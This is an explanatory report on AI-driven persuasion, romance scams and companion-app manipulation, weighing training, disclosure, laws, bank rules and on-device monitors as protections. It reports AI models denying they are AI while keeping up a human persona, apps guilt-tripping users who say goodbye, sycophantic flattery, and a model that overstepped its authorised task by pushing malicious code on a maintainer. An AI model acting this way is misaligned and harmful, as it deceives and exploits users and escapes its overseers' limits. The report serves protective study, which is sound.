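Asking the other person directly whether they are an AI doesn't protect people. Gressel and colleagues instructed three AI models from 2024 and 2025 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times per version. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

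After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpreted oddities they had explained away. But hindsight alone wouldn't tell people which partner to pick, so the volunteers had apparently noticed real clues and lacked a reason to take them seriously.

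This is one of the more hopeful findings for training, because a lesson that makes people seriously consider that a new online friend might be an AI could help them use clues they already have. It would not help users of a companion app, who already know they are talking to an AI, and it might not help against a human scammer or a more convincing AI.

### When a kind message gives nothing away

Most messages in a romance scam are the kind a real friend might send. If a scammer and a friend both write "I hope your interview went well", anyone who judges the message alone must either wrongly flag the friend as manipulative or miss the scammer. Discrimination (d') is therefore zero for both people and software, and training can't change that.

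Gressel and colleagues used an AI to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran every message through three popular safety filters. None of the filters detected the scams. They flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, but always for irrelevant reasons. For example, one filter flagged friendly teasing about awkwardness as harassment.

One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of tax-scam conversations and 76% of online-shopping ones. Those scams contain threats or suspicious payment requests, so its failure with romance-baiting supports the argument about identical messages. The other two filters missed every type of scam because they were built to find abusive language, so their failure is weak evidence about romance-baiting in particular.

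The argument covers only messages viewed one at a time. To see what looking at messages over many days adds, suppose that 1 in 100 new online contacts is a scammer, and that scammers mention their investment success on 20% of days and honest contacts on 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each day as independent.

| What the person has seen | Chance that the contact is a scammer |
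|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| One day, with a mention of investments | 4% |
| 30 days, with mentions on 6 | 40% |
| 60 days, with mentions on 12 | 98% |

One mention of investments is almost no evidence of a scam, but a pattern can eventually be convincing. If the scammer mentioned investments only as often as honest people do, the chance of a scam would stay at 1% however long the conversation lasted. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that looks for patterns such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then gives way to talk of money. Speed alone is a poor sign, because new love can also develop quickly. Convincing evidence may also arrive only after the victim has become attached.

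A person inside the relationship can also consider the other party's motive and final request. These can expose a scammer, who eventually has to ask for something. A companion app often makes no final request, because ordinary conversation is already what its maker wants.

Unintended flattery may offer neither clue. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), researchers found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when those users described harmful or illegal behaviour. A chatbot can praise a good plan and a bad one in the same words, so the user can only tell whether the praise is deserved by checking the plan or by seeing how the chatbot responds when the facts change. The man who quarrelled with his sister could describe the quarrel from her side in a new conversation. If the chatbot then suggested that she might be happier without him, he would learn not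 to put much weight on its first answer. None of these studies tested whether people can learn to do this.

### Noticing pressure and staying anyway

Some manipulation is easy to see in a single message. De Freitas and colleagues identified six tactics that companion apps used when users said goodbye. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The others were making the user feel guilty, demanding an answer, tempting the user with a reason to stay, ignoring the goodbye, and describing the character physically holding the user back.

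Five of the apps used such tactics in 374 of 1,000 farewells, an average of 37%. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none in 200 farewells, so a friendly chatbot can be built without them. An AI model played the user in these conversations and said goodbye after four exchanges. The figures therefore show how the apps treated new users and may not apply to long relationships.

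De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and people could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange in which an imaginary app used the same tactics or replied neutrally, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

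| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Time stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

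People clearly noticed and resented the crudest tactics, which is evidence against the claim that emotional manipulation is invisible. But the tactic that kept people longest, the promise of "one more thing", didn't make them any keener to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They recognised the trick and apparently didn't mind it, much as Friestad and Wright's customer might recognise a compliment as a sales tactic and still buy the coat.

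A company that tested these messages on its users would have good reason to drop the guilt-based messages and keep those that provoke curiosity. Users' resentment may therefore lead companies to remove the tactics people can already spot and keep the ones that bother them least. The extra time was under two minutes, though, even for the strongest tactic, and the experiment can't show whether such messages lead to heavier use over months.

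Knowing that the companion was software didn't stop people from being polite to it. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they responded politely. When one chatbot pleaded not to be left alone, the person replied, "You have been more than enough."

Anger also kept people writing, although it didn't make them stay longer overall. Some stayed just long enough to tell the chatbot off. Someone who learns to recognise guilt trips but argues with them is still replying, which is what the message was meant to achieve, so it would be better to close the app.

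### Rules that don't depend on noticing

People who never send money to anyone they have met only online don't need to work out whether an online friend is genuine. This rule works equally well against human and AI scammers, however kind they are. It will sometimes disappoint an honest friend, but that usually matters little compared with losing one's savings.

The wording matters because romance-baiting victims often don't think they are sending money to anyone. They believe they are investing it for themselves on a trading platform that a trusted friend recommended, and the platform seems safe because they can often withdraw some early gains. A better rule would be never to invest on the advice of someone known only online. The volunteers who installed an app for the AI wouldn't have broken either rule, so installing software needs a separate rule.

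Such rules can also protect people from an AI that no human told to deceive them. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was attempting a security challenge and had gone beyond what its testers had authorised. Carefully reviewing every contribution gives a maintainer some protection, whether or not the contributor is friendly.

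Companion apps need different rules because they may never ask for anything so definite. A user could decide to say goodbye and close the app without reading the reply, which would defeat every farewell tactic in the table. The man with the sister could decide not to cut anyone off before discussing it with another person. Neither rule requires the user to believe that the chatbot is manipulating them. But both rules are untested, and people break rules, especially ones that keep them from something they want.

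### When people don't want to resist

All of these defences assume that people want protection, but a lonely person may value the relationship more than being right about it. Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that people increasingly turn to AI for emotional support and companionship. One of the volunteers who unknowingly befriended the AI agent described talking to it as "almost addictive". According to De Freitas and colleagues, users of the companion app Replika reported reactions resembling grief when it removed its erotic role-play feature.

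Users who stay with an AI companion for comfort aren't necessarily being foolish. A course that treated them all as victims would be wrong about many of them, and they would probably ignore it. The users who most need help are those whose companion is damaging the rest of their lives, and they may be the least willing to look for evidence of the damage.

Scammers look for this reluctance. Gressel and colleagues found that operators select people who seem lonely and eager for connection, and drop those who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Scepticism may therefore work best in the first few messages, before people have a relationship to protect. Training people to voice doubts early could lead a scammer to drop them, even if the training would not help them a month later.

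This protection may weaken as AI takes over the conversations. Operators drop targets who have doubts because weeks of conversation take up a worker's time. An AI can keep talking to thousands of these people at little extra cost, and some of them will eventually be persuaded.

Lonely people may also find it harder to follow the rule of talking to somebody else first, because they may have nobody to talk to. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people who used the chatbot with memory or the one without personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Among those who used the questionnaire-based version, comfort with asking friends and experts did not decline. If longer use has the same effect, some users will become less willing to consult other people as they rely more on the chatbot.

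## Where safeguards can sit, and what each leaves to the user

Passkeys and security keys have solved part of the phishing problem without training anyone. They make a fake login page useless to a thief, even when the victim believes the page is real. No equivalent safeguard exists for persuasion, because nothing in a message shows whether following its advice would do harm. AI companies, banks and lawmakers can still provide much of the protection, but how much depends on who controls the AI.

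### How a passkey defeats a fake page

A passkey is a login credential that people keep on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. A security key is a small physical device that does the same job. Both replace the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys.

1. When a user registers with a site, her device creates a pair of keys for that site's address. The site receives the public key, and the private key stays with her.
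2. When she logs in later, the site sends her device a random number.
3. Her browser reads the address of the page that is asking and looks for a passkey registered to that address.
4. If it finds one, she unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and her device uses the private key to sign the random number together with the address.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the signed address is its own.

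On a fake page, the process stops at step 3. Techlore (2026) gives the example of a copy of PayPal at paypa1.com, with a 1 in place of the final "l". A hurried person may not notice, but the browser finds no passkey for that address. Rolling Thunder Security explains that even if a thief obtained a signature there, it would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it.

The FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys The Journey to Prevent Phishing Pt1* (2025) classes passwords, texted codes, app codes and phone approval prompts as phishable. If a victim types a code into a fake page, the thief can enter it on the real one seconds later.

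The best field evidence is a year-long study of account hijacking that Google published in 2019. A texted code blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. No targeted attack succeeded against people who logged in only with security keys. These people had chosen the strictest option, so they were probably more careful than average. Carefulness is a less likely explanation for what happened at the internet company Cloudflare in 2022, when attackers texted a fake login page to at least 76 employees and three entered their passwords. The attackers still couldn't get in, because they also needed the employees' security keys.

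Passkeys protect an account only if a thief can't get in another way. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* describes a fake page for the trading app Robinhood that copied the real page's passkey button but could still collect passwords, which the app also accepted. Recovery codes can also let a thief in without the passkey.

Attackers can also persuade people to weaken the protection. According to Corbado, a company that sells login software, callers in a July 2026 campaign told employees that they needed to set up a passkey as a security upgrade. The callers obtained each victim's password and login code, then registered their own passkey on the real account without having to break the cryptography. *The Phishing-Resistant Paradox* (Adolfsson, 2026) reports that the security company Okta has also linked a criminal group to phone calls of this kind.

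### Why persuasion has no such check

A passkey checks whether two addresses match. To check advice the same way, a device would need a record of what is true and good for the person receiving it. "You might be happier without your sister" could be cruel advice to one user and sound advice to another whose sister is violent.

Passkeys are also designed on the assumption that the genuine site is safe and the impostor is dangerous. A companion app may be genuine and still flatter its user into a bad decision. In addition, a device can withhold the secret that a thief with a fake page needs, but it leaves the user free to do what a manipulator wants.

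Safeguards against persuasion therefore have to work less directly. They can change how the AI behaves, reveal its purpose, monitor the conversation or slow down the harmful act.

| Safeguard | Criminal posing as a person | Shop's or campaign's chatbot | Companion or assistant | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and app design | Little effect if the criminal runs the model | Some effect | Strong effect | Judging the advice |
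| Disclosure, and ads kept apart from advice | None | Strong effect | Only where someone has instructed the AI to persuade | Weighing the offer |
| Monitor on the user's device | Possible | Possible | Possible | Installing it and heeding it |
| Banks and messaging platforms | Strong effect | Little effect | Little effect | Heeding warnings and reporting losses |

These ratings are judgements about where each safeguard can reach, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

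### Changing the model and the app

A company that trains a model can reward it for being accurate and for disagreeing with users who are wrong, and can stop rewarding it for pleasing users. This matters most for companions and general-purpose assistants, whose flattery often comes from their training.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. By the company's account, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, and the company's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The incident shows that a company can quickly create the problem for everyone who uses a model, and can quickly reverse it without users having to learn anything.

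Training a language model to sound warmer can make it less reliable. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. A companion app that makes its characters as affectionate as possible may therefore give worse advice to the people who rely on it most.

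An app's maker can also change how it measures success. A team that goes by minutes of use has a reason to keep a message that delays goodbyes. If the team went by whether users were glad of the conversation a week later, it might count the same message as a failure. The wellness app Flourish already doesn't use such messages.

A company can stop its chatbot from guilt-tripping users or urging them to drop their friends, and still let it be kind. The usual objection, that people want warmth and may be worse off with a colder chatbot, is a good argument against removing warmth altogether, but not against these limits. Sycophancy is harder to remove because kindness and agreement overlap, and the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that training doesn't separate them automatically.

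A developer's training has less influence over a model's behavior when a business adds its own instructions. All five leading models that Salvi and colleagues tested worked as shopping assistants instructed to promote sponsored books. The training has almost no influence when a criminal uses an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, because anyone can run such a model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

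### Telling users what the chatbot is for

A business that deploys a chatbot knows what it has instructed the chatbot to do, so it can tell users. Disclosing intent roughly halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, but a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to protect the book buyers. For shopping, limiting what sponsors can pay for may work better.

In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books far less often when the chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally. A rule that let sponsors pay for position, but not for how the chatbot described their books, would therefore have removed most of the chatbot's influence without shoppers having to notice anything. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised a similar separation, saying that ads would not affect the answers.

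A dishonest company could make the same promise and break it. But regulators could inspect the chatbot's instructions, which are usually written down. They could also ask the chatbot the same questions with and without a sponsor and compare the answers. Neither check would help against unplanned flattery, which isn't in the instructions, or against scammers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the system was meant to distort people's behaviour or only had that effect. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability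 due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation.

An AI that talked someone out of their savings would probably meet these conditions. A companion AI that delays a goodbye by a minute almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small. Sycophancy can do serious damage but is harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether a technique that emerged from training, without anyone choosing it, was "purposefully" manipulative. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

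Article 50, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure could help someone whose friendly correspondent is really a company's bot, but it does little for the user of a companion app.

The EU's rules on political advertising come closer to intent disclosure. Since October 2025, political ads have had to carry a label with the name of the sponsor and the election or law they concern. They must also link to a notice with details of who paid, how much, and whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. Campaigns need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online. Lawmakers wrote these rules with conventional ads in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to a chatbot that makes a different case to every voter.

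Most of the relevant laws in the United States are state laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although its list names only eleven.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), companion apps must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice must appear when a conversation begins, but this opening notice isn't required more than once a day. It must also appear at least every three hours while a conversation continues. Another section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York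 and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Like New York's law, it requires a plan for responding to suicidal users, and it adds break reminders for users the company knows are minors. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

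In September 2026, California replaced the rules for minors with stricter ones. *SB 1119* (California Legislature, 2026) requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, starting in July 2027, and to submit to independent audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also limits how long minors can chat and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill.

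Laws in Washington and Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027 and deal most directly with emotional manipulation. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop companions from using a list of techniques on minors:

- prompting them to come back for emotional support
- praising them excessively to build attachment
- imitating a romantic relationship
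- showing distress, loneliness or guilt when they want to leave
- encouraging isolation from family or friends
- encouraging them to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list, which covers messages that use distress, guilt or sympathy to stop a minor from leaving, and rewards designed to maximise the time the minor spends with the companion.

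These rules cover much of what researchers have observed, but they leave gaps. Both states address appeals to guilt when a user tries to leave, which users already resent. Neither mentions appeals to curiosity, even though the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Other clauses, such as Washington's on discouraging breaks, might apply if a court read them broadly.

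The larger gap is that Washington's clause on isolation covers only minors. It would protect the man whose chatbot suggested a life without his sister if he were 15. As an adult, he gets a notice every three hours that the companion isn't human. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* argued for extending the ban to everyone, since many adults are vulnerable too.

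Critics say that the laws are too broad. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that "excessive praise" is undefined, and that the clause on isolation may be hard to apply when a child's family is abusive. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that an ordinary brand's chatbot could count as a companion if it is friendly and remembers its customers. Vague rules could lead cautious companies to make their chatbots less helpful in the conversations where a child needs support. But a rule can be precise about some behaviour. For example, it is fairly easy to test whether a chatbot pleads with a child who has said goodbye, and De Freitas and colleagues have shown how.

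### A monitor on the user's side

A program that works for the user could monitor her conversations and warn her about manipulation. Its warnings wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the company behind the chatbot, and it could follow a scammer across weeks of messages. Google added a feature like this to its Messages app in 2025. It looks for conversations that start harmlessly and turn into scams, and it runs on the phone, so the messages don't have to go to Google for analysis.

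Running the monitor on the phone solves only part of the privacy problem. A useful monitor has to read everything, including messages from people who never agreed to it, and may need to keep them for months. Anyone who obtained that record could use it for blackmail. A controlling partner could also install the monitor to spy. A safer design would store a few running measures, such as how often money comes up, and discard the text.

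The evidence that monitors work is mixed. Dismissible alerts reduced compliance in *AI Watchdog*, but the safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every romance-baiting conversation. Better software could look for patterns over time, but harmful conversations are so rare that false alarms would still be a serious problem.

If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, even a monitor that caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 11 false alerts for every correct one. The monitor could instead interrupt only when a suspicious pattern coincides with a risky act, such as a large payment to a new account. Most conversations never involve such an act, so the user would see few alerts, and each would deserve more attention. But this wouldn't protect someone whose AI companion never asks for money.

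### Banks and messaging platforms

Even a criminal who ignores every rule for chatbots has to reach victims and collect their money, so banks and messaging platforms matter most against AI impostors. They don't have to decide whether a friendship is sincere, and they can act against human and AI scammers alike.

#### Slowing the payment

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested different versions of a mock banking app. Each participant considered three payments, one of which was a fraud involving a kitchen renovation, a second-hand laptop or a tax bill. Participants earned money for making the genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one. All three tasks were completed by 8,958 British adults.

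| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | 22% | 57% | 0.9 |
| Added buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank | 10% | 43% | 1.1 |
| The same buttons, with warnings only on risky payments | 4% | 50% | 1.8 |

The d' values are calculated from the percentages, with a refused fraud counted as a hit and an uncompleted genuine payment as a false alarm. The buttons alone made people more hesitant about every payment. Combining the buttons with targeted warnings made people much better at telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones, though they still completed fewer genuine payments than with the ordinary app.

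Warnings that only emphasised the possible loss reduced fraud by 18%, but that effect had disappeared by the third payment, while the buttons remained effective. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who distrust a payment may need a convenient way out more than further information.

A real bank would probably do worse, because the mock app's risk check sometimes raised false alarms but wasn't set up to miss any frauds. Participants also knew that some payments might not be legitimate, and none of them had a relationship with the fraudster. A victim of romance-baiting wants the payment to go through, so she may not use a button that lets her cancel it.

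Some countries let banks or the police temporarily stop a person from sending money. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate. In Singapore, a law that took effect in July 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict a person's account if they believe she is about to send money to a scammer. The order lasts up to 30 days at first, and the police are supposed to use it only after other attempts to convince her have failed. She can still get money for everyday expenses. The law is designed for people who refuse to believe a warning, so it is one of the few safeguards suited to a victim who is attached to the scammer.

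#### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to prevent scams, including by closing the accounts that criminals use to collect money.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses in the rule's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to the rule because the banks with the worst records improved most. The five banks that had received the most scam money for their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. That pattern is encouraging,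 but banks with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next even without a new rule.

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the policy costs banks £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million reduction in losses. If all the extra £39 million lost abroad were fraud that had moved, the net reduction would be only about £34 million, less than the cost. That assumption is pessimistic, and the calculation leaves out the distress that victims avoid. Fraud might also have grown without the policy.

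Frontier Economics found no sign that people become careless when they expect a refund. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because a customer hadn't been careful enough, but this is weak evidence because they also said the standard was hard to apply. Stronger evidence is that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, since people can't rely on a refund they have never heard of. This could change as more people learn about it. In a survey described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, victims who had got their money back said they felt more vigilant afterwards, although people don't judge their own vigilance very reliably.

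The policy's effect on romance-baiting is unknown because victims often take a long time to realise what has happened, and many scams from the first year hadn't come to light when Frontier Economics collected its data. In 594 investment fraud cases handled by the claims firm Refundee, victims took up to 18 months on average to report the fraud, while the deadline for a claim is 13 months. Romance-baiting also often uses cryptocurrency, and the rule doesn't cover payments to crypto exchanges. The British system may therefore protect people least against romance-baiting, the scam most similar to deception by a warm AI impostor.

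In Singapore, under a framework in force since December 2024, a bank pays for a phishing loss if it neglected specific duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed to block scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers losses from fake login pages, but not money that victims sent themselves, as in romance fraud.

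#### Removing the scammer's accounts

British banks object that they alone reimburse victims, even though most scams begin online or by phone, according to their trade association, UK Finance (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator partly agrees. Its *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* calls for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms and promises figures by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

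Platforms can remove scammers before they win anyone's trust. Meta said it took down 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That count doesn't measure how many people this protected, because scammers can open new accounts, and AI makes it easy to start again. But a scammer with a new account has to rebuild the friendship from the beginning. Removing accounts after a few days could therefore do more damage to a six-week scam than to a phishing campaign that needs only one click. Platforms will also remove some innocent people, so they need a quick appeals process.

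### The case against heavy safeguards

Every safeguard that overrides people's choices will sometimes override a good one. An adult may know what a companion app is and still prefer an affectionate one. A person may want to send money to someone she met online, and the relationship may be real. Singapore's account restrictions are the clearest example, because they let the police stop a competent adult from spending her own savings.

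The strength of this objection depends on what the safeguard does. Banning apps from guilt-tripping users takes very little from adults, since few would choose it, but banning romantic role-play would take away something many of them want. Delaying a payment to a new friend is easier to defend than refusing it, because a delay may save the user's money if the friend is a fraud and holds the payment up by only a few days if not.

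Persuasion can also be useful. The AI in *Just the Facts* persuaded people out of conspiracy theories, and a doctor's chatbot might persuade a smoker to quit. A general rule against AI systems that change people's minds would stop both. The EU bans manipulation that causes significant harm, which avoids much of this problem but makes violations harder to prove. Rules against hidden sponsors or false claims have a similar advantage, because honest persuaders can follow them.

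Another worry is that relying on safeguards underestimates people's ability to learn. Companies and banks can't anticipate every trick, and if they take on all the responsibility, people may lose skills they need when a safeguard fails. The British rule is meant to avoid this by reimbursing victims while still requiring them to take account of warnings and report scams promptly. But banks apply the standard for blame inconsistently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others rejected none on those grounds.

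Adams, Sasse and Herley would reply that people should be responsible only for tasks they can manage. It is reasonable to ask someone to report a scam, but not to doubt every friendly message.

### What remains for education

Courses are most useful for things only the user can do, such as reporting a scam. Only about half of British victims of payment scams ask for their money back, according to figures cited by Frontier Economics. A lesson that told people about the refund policy, the deadline and whom to call could help victims even if it never helped anyone detect a scam. Reporting also gives banks and platforms a chance to close accounts before other people lose money. Shame discourages people from reporting, so a course should explain that intelligent people fall for these scams, and avoid humiliating employees who fail a test.

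People also need to know how to check a request through a second channel, one they had before the request arrived. An employee who gets a call about setting up a passkey can hang up and ring the IT desk on its usual number. This works against a cloned voice or a flawless email because it doesn't depend on finding a mistake. A new online friend is harder to check, since that person may have supplied every channel. The user can then check with a bank or a relative instead.

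With a companion app, there is no identity to check, so the user has to test the advice through the second channel. The man could describe the quarrel to a friend who knows his sister. An employer could teach this kind of check in an ordinary security course without asking staff about their private use of chatbots.

The remaining lessons are simple rules about money and secrecy. One is not to invest on the advice of someone known only online. Because scammers can coach their victims to mislead a bank that asks questions, people also need a second rule, such as "If anyone tells you to hide a payment or what to say to your bank, stop the payment." A secrecy rule could also help outside fraud. Washington's law already treats it as a warning sign when a chatbot encourages a child to keep things from trusted adults, and adults could apply the same test to an AI companion that encourages them to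 confide only in it.

People would probably follow these untested rules more often if the surrounding systems made it easy. For example, someone who has promised herself to talk to a relative before making a large transfer may forget in the moment. If her bank holds the payment for two days and asks whom she has told, she has time to remember.
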